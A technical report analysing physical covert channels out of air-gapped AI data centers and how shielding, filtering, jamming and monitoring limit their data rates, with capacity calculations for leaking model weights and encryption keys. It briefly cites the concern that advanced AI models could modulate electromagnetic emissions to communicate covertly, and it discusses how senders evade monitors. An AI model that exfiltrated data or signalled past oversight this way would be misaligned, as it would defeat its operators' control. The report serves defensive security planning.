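# Countermeasures against physical covert channels and their cost at data-center scale

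## What a physical covert channel is and what a defender can change

A physical covert channel is a deliberate signal that leaves an isolated computer through a physical effect not meant for communication. Researchers have moved data out of machines with no network connection using radio emissions from memory chips, the noise of cooling fans, blinking status lights and the current a processor draws from the mains. These channels matter to anyone who relies on an air gap, the separation of a computer or network from all outside networks. Governments, banks and operators of critical infrastructure use air gaps. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes an air-gapped network for training and running the most capable AI models, strong enough to keep out the world's best-equipped intelligence services. The proposal is mainly meant to protect the model weights,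 the trained parameters of an AI model, which often run to terabytes.

### Sender, medium and receiver

Every physical covert channel needs a sender, a medium and a receiver. The sender is malicious software, or hardware hidden in the machine, that varies a physical quantity to encode the data. The medium (air, metal, water, a power cable, a magnetic field) carries the variation to the receiver, which can be anything from a visitor's smartphone to a specialized antenna across the street.

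A covert channel differs from a side channel in that its sender and receiver cooperate. The *covert channel* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, refers to "two cooperating entities" that transfer information in violation of a system's security policy. In a side channel, a physical effect leaks information unintentionally, and an eavesdropper tries to interpret it. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study and control of these compromising emanations.

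Terminology varies between sources, which can mislead. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, includes deliberate signals from hidden hardware under "side channels". Carrara's 2016 thesis on covert channels across air gaps covers only channels between "physically unmodified" systems, which excludes hidden hardware. Below, "covert channel" includes channels created by either malicious software or hidden hardware.

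Jaikaran and Benson (2026), in *Background on TEMPEST*, recommend encryption as one protection against emanations, since an eavesdropper who reconstructs the signal recovers only ciphertext. Encryption does much less against a covert channel, because malicious code that can reach the data after the machine has decrypted it can send the decrypted data.

In ordinary exfiltration, stolen files leave over a network connection or on a USB drive. *Mind The Gap* (Guri, 2024) cites a count of more than 17 malware frameworks aimed at air-gapped networks, including Stuxnet and Agent.btz, and discusses them as a problem of removable drives. After Agent.btz got into a classified US military network, the Department of Defense banned removable flash drives from government computers. The physical channels in Guri's review come from research papers, many of them his own, so an operator who has not yet secured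 USB ports has little reason to worry about channels such as fan noise.

The media fall into seven groups, and their published data rates span many orders of magnitude. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) tabulates some of the experiments; the other rates below come from MIRI and Guri. The middle column covers software that exploits parts already in the machine, and the right-hand column equipment built to transmit.

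| Medium | Using the machine's own parts | Using purpose-built hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | Memory chips: 300,000 bit/s at point-blank range, 100,000 bit/s through 15 cm of concrete | Hidden transmitter; the rate depends on its power and bandwidth |
| Magnetic | Processor load: 40 bit/s at 1.5 m, through a metal cage | 100 bit/s through 1 mm of aluminum |
| Conducted | Processor load on mains wiring: up to 1,000 bit/s | Several million bit/s, as with household power-line modems |
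| Acoustic | Speakers: 10 to 166 bit/s | 800,000 bit/s at 0.7 m, 180,000 bit/s at 6 m |
| Vibration | Vibration through a table to a phone | 17 million bit/s through 63.5 mm of steel |
| Optical | Keyboard lights: hundreds of bit/s | Hidden optical fiber, or extra wavelengths on an existing one |
| Thermal | Processor heat: 1 to 8 bits per hour | Little to gain, because heat changes slowly |

These results come from laboratory tests under different conditions, so they cannot be used to rank the media for a real building. The steel-plate figure, for instance, depended on transducers pressed with gel against clean, flat metal. Most of the software-only rates are low, and the memory-chip result is the exception. Choi and colleagues conclude from their tests, which reached at most 1 bit/s, that such a channel suits short, high-value secrets and not bulk data.

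### How much a channel can carry

Engineers compare signal strengths in decibels (dB). The number of decibels between two powers is ten times the base-10 logarithm of their ratio, so 10 dB is a factor of ten, 20 dB a factor of a hundred and 60 dB a factor of a million. Losses in decibels add, so if a wall weakens a signal by 30 dB and the distance beyond it by another 20 dB, the signal arrives 50 dB weaker, at one hundred-thousandth of its original power.

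What counts at the receiver is the signal-to-noise ratio, the power of the signal there divided by the power of the noise. The Shannon–Hartley theorem turns this ratio into a channel capacity, the highest error-free data rate that the channel allows:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

A channel's capacity is C = B log₂(1 + S/N), where C is in bits per second, B is the bandwidth (the width of the frequency band in use) in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. If a channel is 1 kHz wide and its signal is as strong as the noise, S/N is 1 and the channel carries at most 1,000 bit/s. Weakening the signal by 20 dB lowers S/N to 0.01 and the capacity to about 14 bit/s, but sending a 256-bit encryption key at that rate still takes only 18 seconds.

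The same 20 dB achieves less against a strong signal. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1,000 (30 dB), the 1 kHz channel carries nearly 10,000 bit/s, and a loss of 20 dB leaves about 3,500. While the signal is well above the noise, each 10 dB of loss removes a fixed amount, about 3,300 bit/s in this example, but once it is well below the noise, capacity is almost proportional to signal power and each 10 dB divides it by about ten. A defender therefore cannot convert decibels of protection into a data rate without knowing the initial signal strength, which the sender of a covert channel can partly choose.

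Bandwidth explains most of the spread in the table. Heat rises and falls over minutes, and magnetic fields get through metal only at low frequencies, so both channels give the sender little bandwidth. MIRI leaves them out of its proposed defenses for this reason. Radio offers far more bandwidth. By MIRI's calculation, holding a sender with a full gigahertz of spectrum to 1,000 bit/s requires a signal-to-noise ratio of −62 dB, less than a millionth. The sender cannot gain indefinitely by spreading over more spectrum, because a wider band also lets in more noise. Once the signal is far below the noise, the achievable rate depends only on the signal's total power relative to the noise power per hertz.

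Capacity is the maximum rate of a single channel. Real devices fall short of it, but a building contains many channels. MIRI calculates the combined capacity of power cables fitted with commercial filters, which still let through frequencies up to around 10 kHz. Each cable could carry 10,000 bit/s at a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, or about 66,000 bit/s at 20 dB. MIRI counts 64 such cables in a block of eight server racks, which together could carry between 640,000 and 4.3 million bit/s.

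### The reference hall and the attacker inside it

A fixed example shows how these sums grow with the size of a facility. The reference hall is a hypothetical data center with 28,800 AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run AI models. It consists of 50 scalable units, each with eight racks of 72 accelerators, for a total of 400 racks. The scalable unit is an Nvidia configuration, and MIRI also draws its defenses around it. At 64 power cables per unit, the hall has 3,200, and the ceilings on their leak rates add up to at least 32 million bit/s. No one would come close to that rate, because it would require a sender and a receiver on every cable. Still, a leak that looks negligible at one rack could occur at any of the 400.

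This report also assumes that the attacker already has code running on the hall's machines, or hardware hidden in them. Guri divides an attack on an air-gapped network into infiltration, data collection and exfiltration, and physical covert channels belong to the last phase. The assumption is strong but reasonable for this target. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion, with access through insiders, supply-chain compromise and physical intrusion. MIRI assumes that the attacker can hide hardware inside servers where a trained inspector would probably miss it.

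Most organizations probably don't need to worry about physical covert channels. Jaikaran and Benson observe that conventional cyberattacks succeed so often that spies seldom need emanations, "except in the most unique circumstances". An air-gapped hall full of valuable model weights is a strong example of such circumstances.

### Sorting the defenses

Shielding, filtering and distance all lower S. A shield is a conducting enclosure that weakens outgoing radio waves. It is less effective at low frequencies, where fields penetrate further into metal. A filter is a circuit that blocks unwanted frequencies on a cable, which also narrows B. Distance spreads the signal out before anyone can collect it. All three are useful against an attacker already inside because the defender doesn't need to know what the sender is. A steel wall weakens emissions from a memory chip and an undiscovered transmitter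 alike, provided they use the same frequencies.

Masking raises N by hiding the signal in added or ambient noise. The noise has to cover the whole band that the sender might use. MIRI adds that the attacker must be unable to predict it, since a receiver that knows the noise can subtract it.

Other measures target the sender. An operator can order servers without speakers, radios or indicator lights. For the parts that have to stay, smoothing uses hardware or firmware to hold fan speeds, clock rates or power draw steady, so that malicious code has less to vary. Both measures help against a software-only attacker, who must use the components already in the machine, but they do nothing about a transmitter soldered in at the factory.

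Controlled perimeters and sweeps target the receiver. A controlled perimeter is the area around the equipment from which the operator can exclude unauthorized receivers. A technical surveillance countermeasures (TSCM) sweep is a specialist search of a site for hidden transmitters, receivers and other surveillance devices. Both measures assume that the operator can tell which devices to trust, so an employee's phone or a second compromised computer inside the perimeter evades them.

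Monitoring works by raising the risk of being caught. MIRI shows how it enters the same formula as the rest:

C ≤ B log₂(1 + P_covert · a / P_jamming)

P_covert is the strongest signal the sender will risk emitting under monitoring by sensors and inspectors, a is the fraction of it that survives shielding and filtering, and P_jamming is the power of the defender's noise. A sensitive monitor therefore weakens the signal before the shield does, because the sender must emit less power to avoid detection. Guri is less optimistic about sensors because environmental noise causes many false alarms, and he notes that malware with high enough privileges can bypass monitoring software on the machine.

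The value of deterrence depends on who the attacker is. MIRI wrote for the unusual case of a future AI treaty, under which foreign inspectors monitor a data center whose owner is suspected of cheating. Such an owner loses everything the first time it is caught. A thief who wants an encryption key may not care about being detected once he has it, so monitoring helps an operator protect secrets mostly when it is fast enough for the operator to cut off the signal or replace the key.

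### Four older answers to a related problem

In a January 27, 2026 memorandum to Senator Ron Wyden, Jaikaran and Benson of the Congressional Research Service describe how the US government has dealt with emanations since World War II and list four responses. Distancing keeps a zone of many hundreds of feet around a device. Shielding blocks emanations at the device or at the walls of the room. Masking runs many devices at once, so that an eavesdropper has trouble isolating one stream of data. Filtering adds something to an emanation, or removes something from it, to interfere with its travel.

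The main historical source here is *TEMPEST*, an article that the National Security Agency released in 2007. During World War II, a researcher at Bell Labs noticed that an encryption machine produced a spike on a distant oscilloscope whenever it stepped, and that he could read the message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this would work in the field. Bell engineers then set up about 80 feet from a working cryptographic center in New York, recorded its signals for an hour, and three or four hours later produced about 75 percent of the text. Bell proposed shielding, filtering and masking, and built a machine with the first two. The Signal Corps rejected it because the enclosure trapped heat, made maintenance extremely difficult and got in the way of the controls. Commanders were told instead to control a zone about 100 feet across.

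Distance was first used as a fallback when shielding proved a nuisance. The same trade-off returned after the CIA rediscovered the problem in 1951. Filters on power and signal lines worked fairly well, but radiation through the air continued, so a new rule required cryptographic centers to control 200 feet in all directions, run at least ten teletypewriters at once, or get a waiver. NSA concedes that the 200-foot figure was arbitrary. It was the largest zone that most stations could reasonably control.

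In the formula, distancing and shielding lower the signal, and masking raises the noise. The memorandum's "filtering" can do either, because adding radiation to an emanation is a kind of masking. NSA uses the word only for stopping signals that travel along power and signal lines. This narrower sense is more useful because it separates measures that lower S from those that raise N. The list omits measures against the sender and the receiver, but both have been tried. By 1955 engineers had altered teletypewriters so that all relays fired together, giving one spike per character instead of five, but the size of the spike still varied with the character, so analysts could still read it. An attempt to make every signal identical proved impractical. In 1962 an officer in Japan, on a routine inspection of his 200-foot zone, found a concealed antenna on a hospital about 100 feet away, but the antenna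 was gone by the next day.

The larger gap is that these measures dealt mostly with machines that leaked by accident. The memorandum's one remark about data centers is that cloud computing brings masking, distance and hardening "as a side benefit". This is plausible for accidental leaks, though Jaikaran and Benson give no measurements and the government's technical specifications for TEMPEST are not public. It is less plausible for a deliberate sender. Suppose that malicious code controls one of the reference hall's 400 racks, that every rack emits equal power in the band the code uses, and that all the racks are equally far from the receiver. The signal-to-noise ratio is then 1 to 399, or −26 dB, and a 1 kHz channel can still carry 3.6 bit/s, enough to send a 256-bit key in a little over a minute. A receiver closer to the compromised rack would do better, and so would code that signaled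 from many racks in unison.

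## How much leakage is acceptable

A covert channel running at 3.6 bit/s is fast enough to steal a key but would need some 70,000 years to carry out a terabyte of model weights. An operator therefore has to decide how much leakage of which data is tolerable before choosing a shield or a filter. Two proposals from 2026 differ widely. Version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard (March), by Thiergart and colleagues, calls for racks that weaken emissions by 100 dB, a factor of ten billion. Two months later, MIRI argued that a few thousand bits per second could be allowed to escape.

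### What the SL5 Standard requires

SL5 is the top of a five-level scale that RAND, a US research organization, introduced in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level corresponds to an attacker that the defenses should withstand. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI, puts amateurs at level 1, cybercrime syndicates and insiders at level 3, and a state that has made the target a priority at level 5. *Picking AI's Brain*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists side channels among RAND's attack vectors because they can expose the key that opens access to the weights. An engineer can't determine from the attacker alone how many decibels of attenuation a wall needs.

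Thiergart and colleagues propose two layers of protection. The outer layer is the Red Zone, which covers any area where machines process or store protected information. Operators must build it to a subset of ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive material, with radio shielding, dedicated power conditioning and no wireless devices. For emanations, their standard cites a 1992 government memorandum on laboratory tests, but it sets no attenuation figure for the walls. The inner layer is the rack, where any system in a Weight Enclave that processes a protected model must sit in an enclosure that meets NSA specification 94-106 or an equivalent. Thiergart and colleagues give the specification as 100 dB of attenuation from 1 kHz to 10 GHz.

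A room built to ICD 705 often relies on its distance from the edge of the site and is not by itself secure against radio leakage, according to *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design*, a trade article in In Compliance Magazine. A room built to NSA 94-106 needs a shield on all six sides, special doors, and filters.

One reason Thiergart and colleagues give for the racks is unusual: "Advanced AI models could potentially modulate EM emissions for covert communication." They cite no demonstration of this, and they leave measures aimed specifically at misaligned AI to later revisions. If the concern is sound, it exposes a gap in another of their controls, the Weight Enclave. The enclave runs only tested and signed code, which keeps out ordinary malware but not the protected model, because the enclave exists to run it.

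NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), which is the text of 94-106, requires 100 dB from 1 kHz to 10 GHz for the filters on incoming power. It sets a separate schedule for the enclosure's own attenuation, and its acceptance tests cover magnetic fields, electric fields and radio waves separately, each at its own set of frequencies. An enclosure that provides 100 dB across that whole range is hard to buy. The specification sheet for one shielded rack, ETS-Lindgren's *Test Enclosures 5260 SRE* (2026), lists 100 dB at 10 GHz, but at 1 kHz only 25 dB against electric fields and 10 dB against magnetic fields. Read literally, the SL5 Standard requires a magnetic shield a billion times better than this rack's at 1 kHz. The shortfall hardly matters for weights, because magnetic channels are so slow, but it might matter for keys, since the 40 bit/s that Guri's group got through a metal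 cage would leak a key in about six seconds.

Thiergart and colleagues have not decided whether shielding must meet the full NSA attenuation specification or a reduced one. They also leave open which TEMPEST zone class the Red Zones need, how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression that several zones share, and whether a Weight Enclave needs separation by rack, room or building. The zone class is a rating of how much signals weaken before reaching ground the operator doesn't control. The choice of separation is expensive because training and inference both need direct access to the weights. A reference hall devoted to a protected model would therefore need 400 shielded racks if separation is by rack, or one very large shield if it is by building.

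Public standards offer little help in deciding how much leakage is acceptable. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis, finds that current data-center standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations outside classified environments. The newest federal text, draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), sets no emanation requirement either. It covers only the computing environment and leaves the site, the building, and the power and cooling systems to a "correlative initiative". It mentions side channels as a risk between tenants who share hardware and as a way to steal credentials from the management processors on server boards, and it notes that some high-security centers can limit the data rate at their gateways. Work on the building side has begun. A July workshop agenda from NIST (2026)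 includes a talk by Luis Cosio, a co-author of the SL5 Standard, on "AI705", an overlay on ICD 705 for AI.

### The case for tolerating a few kilobits per second

MIRI considers a different case, a treaty under which inspectors would tap a data center's optical links to check that it runs only declared models and does no unreported training. The owner might use a covert channel to send data around the taps. MIRI proposes limiting such channels to single-digit kilobits per second in and out of each rack or block of racks. It estimates that this would cost less than 1% of the cluster's price and expects it to be far cheaper than stopping every leak. The proposal rests on the premises that weights are too large to move at such a rate, that secret training needs far more bandwidth, and that the owner loses if inspectors catch him even once. MIRI based its argument on a three-week literature survey,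 and it expects treaty members to want a prototype and adversarial tests before they trust such a design.

The arithmetic on weights is correct. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, has 560 billion bits of weights, which take about three and a half years to send at 5,000 bit/s. An attacker who rounds each parameter to four bits halves the time but loses some model quality. However, MIRI's cap applies to each perimeter, and the reference hall contains 50 scalable units. MIRI notes that a modern rack has enough memory for more than two copies of the largest frontier models. In a hall that serves a single model, every unit could therefore hold all the weights and send a different fiftieth of them. The right-hand column below shows that case.

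| Data | 1 bit/s | 5,000 bit/s (one unit) | 250,000 bit/s (50 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit key | 4 minutes | 0.05 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| 1 megabyte of source code | 3 months | 27 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 70 billion parameters (70 gigabytes) | 18,000 years | 3.5 years | 26 days |
| 1 trillion parameters (1 terabyte) | 250,000 years | 51 years | 1 year |

An attack on that scale would need a working sender in every unit and receivers able to tell the signals apart, which would be hard even for a state. Still, an operator using MIRI's number should apply it to the whole building. A building-wide total of 5,000 bit/s allows each unit 100 bit/s.

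The top two rows are a bigger problem for the premise, because much of what an AI company wants to hide is small. RAND chose to focus on weights partly because their size makes theft easier to monitor or prevent, and observed that a model's architecture is much smaller and can leave through a network or in an engineer's head. A later RAND report on algorithmic insights, the techniques behind a model's performance, adds that they can leak through low-bandwidth channels such as conversations and visible screens. Encryption keys are smaller still, and leaking one can expose terabytes of data. Thiergart and colleagues require encryption for any drive that carries weights between enclaves, so a thief who has stolen such a drive needs only the key to read the weights.

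The standard for Weight Enclaves also relies on the size of the weights. It calls for hardware that caps each enclave's outbound data rate at a level that makes stealing the model infeasible in any useful time, and it explicitly assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave. It does not yet set the cap. If an operator wants a one-terabyte model to take at least ten years to steal, the total outflow through the network cable and covert channels combined must stay under about 25,000 bit/s. By this reckoning, it makes little sense to hold covert channels to near zero while the cable carries megabits per second, except that the operator can inspect what goes through the cable.

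The claim about training concerns a cheating owner. A few kilobits per second is far too little for standard training, which keeps a copy of the model on each group of chips and synchronizes the copies constantly. MIRI concedes, though, that a cheater could manage with far less bandwidth than standard training uses, at a moderate loss of performance per unit of computation, but gives no figure for how much less. If units exchanged updates for a 70-billion-parameter model compressed a thousandfold, each exchange would take 31 hours at 5,000 bit/s, which allows about 70 exchanges in three months. Whether this could produce a useful model is an open question.

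Inference looks easier for the cheater. MIRI calls the rate "borderline useless" for inference spread across several perimeters, but a model that fits inside one unit doesn't need to be spread. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens (word fragments), each token takes at most 17 bits, so 5,000 bit/s carries nearly 300 tokens per second, enough for a fair number of hidden users. The owner would first have to get an undeclared model into the unit, which takes years over the same channel, and MIRI would add periodic memory wipes to remove it. This protection depends on inspectors finding any hidden drive that could hold a copy of the model.

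None of this concerns a thief, who wants the model and not the use of the building's chips.

The remaining option is detection. MIRI borrows the idea of a covert adversary from a 2007 cryptography paper. Such an adversary cheats whenever the risk of being caught is low, so each added detector makes cheating less attractive. MIRI contrasts this with ordinary security, where the defender guards a secret and can fail through a single mistake. A foreign intelligence service caught stealing weights loses the operation and perhaps an insider. That is a real loss, but much smaller than the one a covert adversary faces, and the service may be able to deny everything.

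For slow transfers the argument still holds, though more weakly, because the thief has to stay hidden throughout. If monitors have a chance q of detecting the signal on any one day, independently of other days, it goes undetected for n days with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Sending 70 billion parameters at 5,000 bit/s takes about 1,300 days. Monitors with a one-in-a-thousand chance per day would catch the sender before the end about 73% of the time, and monitors with a one-in-a-hundred chance almost certainly would. The operator can then stop the rest of the transfer, whether or not the thief fears punishment. Sending a key takes minutes or less, so the same monitors would almost never detect it in time.

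Guarding against theft is also easier than verifying a treaty in one respect, because the operator chooses the hardware, the software and the people who come in. In the treaty case, the suspect runs the building and can put a receiver next to the rack, and the inspectors can't trust anything he has installed. A thief has to smuggle a receiver in or pick up the signal from outside, where it is weaker.

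### From a data rate to decibels

A tolerated rate becomes an engineering target when one solves the capacity formula for the signal-to-noise ratio:

S/N = 2^(C/B) − 1

To hold a channel's capacity to 1% of its bandwidth, C/B is 0.01, so S/N must be no more than 0.007, or about −22 dB. The same calculation with C/B at one millionth gives the −62 dB quoted earlier for 1,000 bit/s in 1 GHz. When C is much smaller than B, S/N is close to 0.69 × C/B, so every tenfold cut in the tolerated rate requires lowering S/N by another 10 dB. A cap of 5,000 bit/s in 1 GHz requires −55 dB. If a building-wide cap allows each of 50 units to leak 100 bit/s, each unit must be held to −72 dB.

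These are signal-to-noise ratios at the receiver, and shielding is only one way to lower them. If the unshielded signal would arrive as strong as the noise, 62 dB of shielding brings the ratio to −62 dB. If it would arrive a thousand times stronger than the noise, reaching the same ratio takes 92 dB. MIRI plans to get much of the reduction from jamming and from monitors that force the sender to keep its signal weak. It also cites tests in which some enclosures built to the 94-106 specification reached 100 dB of attenuation between 100 MHz and 10 GHz.

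The same formula can inform the open question of whether to require full or reduced attenuation. The table uses 80 dB as an example of a reduced specification. The rates are theoretical maximums, calculated on the assumption that the sender can use a full gigahertz and that every unit in the hall is leaking.

| Signal without a shield | Shield | Rate per unit | 1 terabyte from 50 units | 256-bit key from one unit |
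|---|---|---|---|---|
| As strong as the noise | 80 dB | 14 bit/s | 350 years | 18 seconds |
| As strong as the noise | 100 dB | 0.14 bit/s | 35,000 years | 30 minutes |
| 1,000 times the noise | 80 dB | 14,000 bit/s | 4 months | 0.02 seconds |
| 1,000 times the noise | 100 dB | 144 bit/s | 35 years | 2 seconds |

The reduced specification is more than enough to protect weights if the signal is weak, which is more likely when malicious software can use only the machine's own parts. It is not enough if every unit contains a strong hidden transmitter, unless inspection or monitoring rules that out. With the full 100 dB, stealing the terabyte takes 35 years even if every unit has such a transmitter.

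Neither specification protects a key. For a 256-bit key to take a year to leak over a gigahertz of bandwidth, the signal-to-noise ratio would have to fall to about −142 dB. A rack with 100 dB of attenuation falls 42 dB short of that, even when the signal starts out no stronger than the noise. An operator can't reasonably require that much attenuation across 400 racks. It is more practical to keep keys on very few machines and to replace the keys often enough that a leaked one soon stops working.

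## How liquid cooling and dense racks change what leaks

The shielding a hall needs depends on the signal's strength before it reaches the shield, and most published measurements of that strength come from desktop computers in quiet rooms. *Fansmitter* (2016) used a phone to record a single computer fan from one meter away and then from four. The memory-chip channel that reached 100,000 bit/s through concrete used a PC with DDR3, an older type of memory. An AI rack has different memory and cooling, sits in much louder surroundings, and often draws power in step with thousands of other machines.

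### Two generations of rack

The GB300 NVL72, an Nvidia design with 72 accelerators, combines liquid and air cooling. Lenovo, one of its sellers, lists a draw of 135 kW with peaks of 155 kW and says liquid removes about 90% of the heat. Fans remove the rest. Each of the 18 compute trays has eight fans, so a rack has 144 and the reference hall has 57,600. A rack needs 59 liters of coolant per minute when the supply is at 25 °C and 177 when it is at 45 °C. For the previous model, the GB200, QCT (2025) gives a coolant flow of up to 130 liters per minute, and Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB200 NVL72* lists 125 to 135 kW.

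The next generation, Vera Rubin, has no fans. According to NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* (2026), liquid cools every chip and networking component, and sealed front panels replace the perforated panels used on air-cooled servers. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists up to 240 kW per rack. The reference hall would draw about 54 MW with GB300 racks and up to 96 MW with Vera Rubin.

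The table compares both generations with an air-cooled hall. "Inferred" means the direction was derived from specifications or physics, not tested in a hall.

| Channel | GB300 (some fans) | Vera Rubin (no fans) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan noise | Falls somewhat | Gone indoors, remains outdoors | Inferred |
| Other audible sound | About the same | Rises, because the hall is quieter | Noise levels reported, effect inferred |
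| Radio | Unknown | Unknown | No measurements |
| Magnetic fields | Probably rises | Probably rises | Inferred from current |
| Sound and voltage in coolant | New path | New path | Estimates and bench tests |
| Power draw | Rises for synchronized training | Rises for synchronized training | Swings measured, signaling inferred |
| Phones and visitors | Probably falls | Probably falls | No figures |

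### Sound, with and without fans

In an air-cooled server, malicious code can change the fan speed by making the processor work harder. This is more difficult in a GB300 tray, where liquid cools the processors and the fan speed depends on the temperatures of the air-cooled parts, such as drives and network modules. The management controller, a small separate computer on the server board, sets the fan speed, so an attacker would probably need to compromise the controller. This is possible, since Guo and Tomlinson list insecure remote interfaces and memory exploits among the known weaknesses of these controllers.

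The fans that remain are loud. Lenovo estimates 92 dB(A) (decibels adjusted for human hearing) at the back of a GB300 rack. *Noise Emissions from Hyperscale AI Data Centers* (Bray and Dominici, 2026) collects vendor and trade-press figures of 85 to 95 dB(A) for air-cooled aisles and 65 to 75 for liquid-cooled facilities. By that comparison, a GB300 hall is as noisy as an air-cooled one, even though liquid removes most of its heat. A phone behind the rack would have to pick out one of 144 fans. If all were equally loud and equally far away, that fan's signal would arrive about 22 dB below the noise of the others.

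Removing the fans eliminates them as a sender, but it also removes noise that hid other sounds. A background 20 dB quieter cancels out 20 dB of shielding for any remaining audible source, which might be a pump, an electronic component that whines under load, or a hidden loudspeaker.

The effect on ultrasound is unclear. The purpose-built transducers in MIRI's survey work between 55 and 400 kHz, far above human hearing, and dB(A) readings give almost no information about noise at those frequencies. A hall's audible noise therefore can't be relied on to mask their signals.

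Both air-cooled and liquid-cooled data centers need outdoor fans, because the heat still has to reach the air. Large fans produce a tone at a frequency equal to the number of blades times the revolutions per second. Bray and Dominici describe consultants who found a 118 Hz tone in broadcast audio from a North Dakota data center and matched it to six-blade fans turning at about 1,180 revolutions per minute. Transformers hum at twice the mains frequency, and part of the hum varies with load. Both sounds can therefore act as a slow side channel, carrying some information about a building's cooling or power use beyond its fence. It is unknown whether an attacker inside the hall could turn either into a useful covert channel. Bray and Dominici found no peer-reviewed, calibrated acoustic measurements of any named US hyperscale facility.

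### Radio, magnetic fields and people

A metal case weakens a circuit board's radio emissions, but it may not do much if it isn't designed as a shield. MIRI cites a range of about 3 meters for the memory-chip channel when the PC had a metal case, and more than 8 meters with tempered glass. If signal power falls with the square of distance, the metal case weakened the signal by only about 9 dB more than the glass did. Vera Rubin's sealed panels might block more than perforated ones, but they are designed for cooling, and radio waves can still escape through a seam or cable opening.

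Accelerators use high-bandwidth memory in the same package as the processor, so its connections are much shorter than those of a desktop memory module and probably radiate less. The GB300's general-purpose processors use a different type of memory, mounted on the board. There seem to be no published covert-channel tests of either type in an AI rack.

There also seem to be no published measurements of radio noise inside such a hall. The noise is surely higher than in an office, but identical machines running at the same clock rates put much of it at the same frequencies, so a hidden transmitter could use a quieter band between them. Lenovo lists compliance with the US limits for commercial equipment, but those limits are meant to protect radio reception and are not a measure of what a sensitive receiver could pick up.

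Magnetic fields depend on current, and these racks carry a lot of it. GIGABYTE's *AI DLC Rack NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* lists a 54-volt bus bar, the metal conductor that feeds the trays, rated for 5,000 amperes. At 240 kW it would carry about 4,400 amperes. The outgoing and return conductors run close together, so their fields mostly cancel at a distance, and the increase over a desktop's field is smaller than the increase in current. Low bandwidth remains the main limit on magnetic channels.

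Published experiments commonly use a smartphone as the receiver, but a visitor carrying one is a less likely threat in a restricted hall. People still have to enter the hall to replace failed hardware. Guo and Tomlinson describe hardware failures as daily and sometimes hourly events at AI scale, and Lenovo recommends keeping spare trays equal to at least 2% of those installed, or 144 trays for the reference hall.

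### Coolant as a signal path

Liquid cooling creates a physical connection between racks that an air-cooled hall doesn't have. A coolant distribution unit pumps liquid through the racks in a closed loop. A heat exchanger passes the heat to the building's water loop, which carries it out of the hall to outdoor coolers. Supermicro (2025) offers a 250 kW unit that sits inside a rack and a 1.8 MW unit that stands in the row. According to Lenovo, a GB300 rack puts about 118 kW into liquid, so one 1.8 MW unit could serve 15 racks. Those racks would share a continuous body of liquid.

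Sound travels well through liquid and the metal that holds it. MIRI expects a water-filled pipe to carry far more than hundreds of bits per second but concedes that there are few strong case studies. One experiment it cites reached 4 million bit/s through layers of steel, water and steel. Another reached 19,200 bit/s through two steel plates with 100 mm of fluid between them. Both experiments sent sound across the layers, not along a pipe with bends, hoses, valves and a running pump, each of which would weaken the signal or add noise. The heat exchanger probably isn't a reliable barrier to sound, because it is thin metal with liquid on both sides.

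Only a calculation supports the electrical path. MIRI considers a column of treated water 2 meters long and one square centimeter in cross-section, with a resistance of about 20 million ohms. It assumes a bandwidth of 100 kHz, a 10-millivolt transmitter and no noise except the water's thermal noise, about 0.2 millivolts. From these inputs, MIRI calculates a signal-to-noise ratio of 34 dB and a capacity of 1.5 million bit/s. The Shannon–Hartley formula gives about 1.1 million for the same inputs, but MIRI describes its result as an order-of-magnitude estimate that no one has independently verified, and uses "hundreds of kbps" as its conservative figure.

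The noise assumption is more doubtful, because real coolant flows past pumps and power electronics that switch large currents. If they induced 10 millivolts of interference in the same band, the ceiling would fall to 100,000 bit/s, and at one volt it would be about 14 bit/s. Lenovo specifies stainless steel for the rack's manifolds, the pipes that distribute coolant to the trays. If the steel is grounded, its contact with the liquid should drain away much of the signal. MIRI proposes grounding the pipes and water as a defense, so an ordinary rack may already have part of it.

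All these rates are for purpose-built hidden hardware, with a transducer pressed against the pipe or an electrode in the liquid. Ordinary servers have neither, so malicious software would have to signal through the cooling system itself. According to Lenovo, coolant flow in the GB300 doesn't respond to chip temperature, so changing the workload can't vary the flow. Changing the workload can warm the returning liquid, but that signal is slow. An attacker who controlled the pumps could perhaps do more, but there seem to be no tests of that.

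The coolant loop is therefore a serious concern for a defender mainly where the attacker can plant hardware. It also affects any shield around the racks, because the pipes have to pass through the shield. The discussion of shield openings below covers how to break that path.

### Thousands of machines in step

Jaikaran and Benson suggested that cloud computing has the side benefit of hiding individual machines, and the premise is sound for ordinary cloud services. *EasyRider* (2026) describes data centers that run tens or hundreds of millions of small jobs. Control software staggers their starts, so total power changes slowly, over minutes or hours. But during large-model training, thousands of accelerators compute, stop to exchange results, and start again in unison. *EasyRider* reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in fractions of a second, every few seconds. That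 would be a swing of 43 to 51 MW in the reference hall.

Utilities can already see this from outside. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, describes a yearlong grid record from the Virginia utility Dominion. The record showed a power cycle of about 0.40 Hz that engineers first mistook for a stability problem and later traced to a data-center workload. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) argues that if one training job runs across several sites, the power draw of every site follows the same timing. These accidental leaks reveal a job's rhythm and not its data, but they show that synchronized load remains visible at the grid connection despite the power equipment in between.

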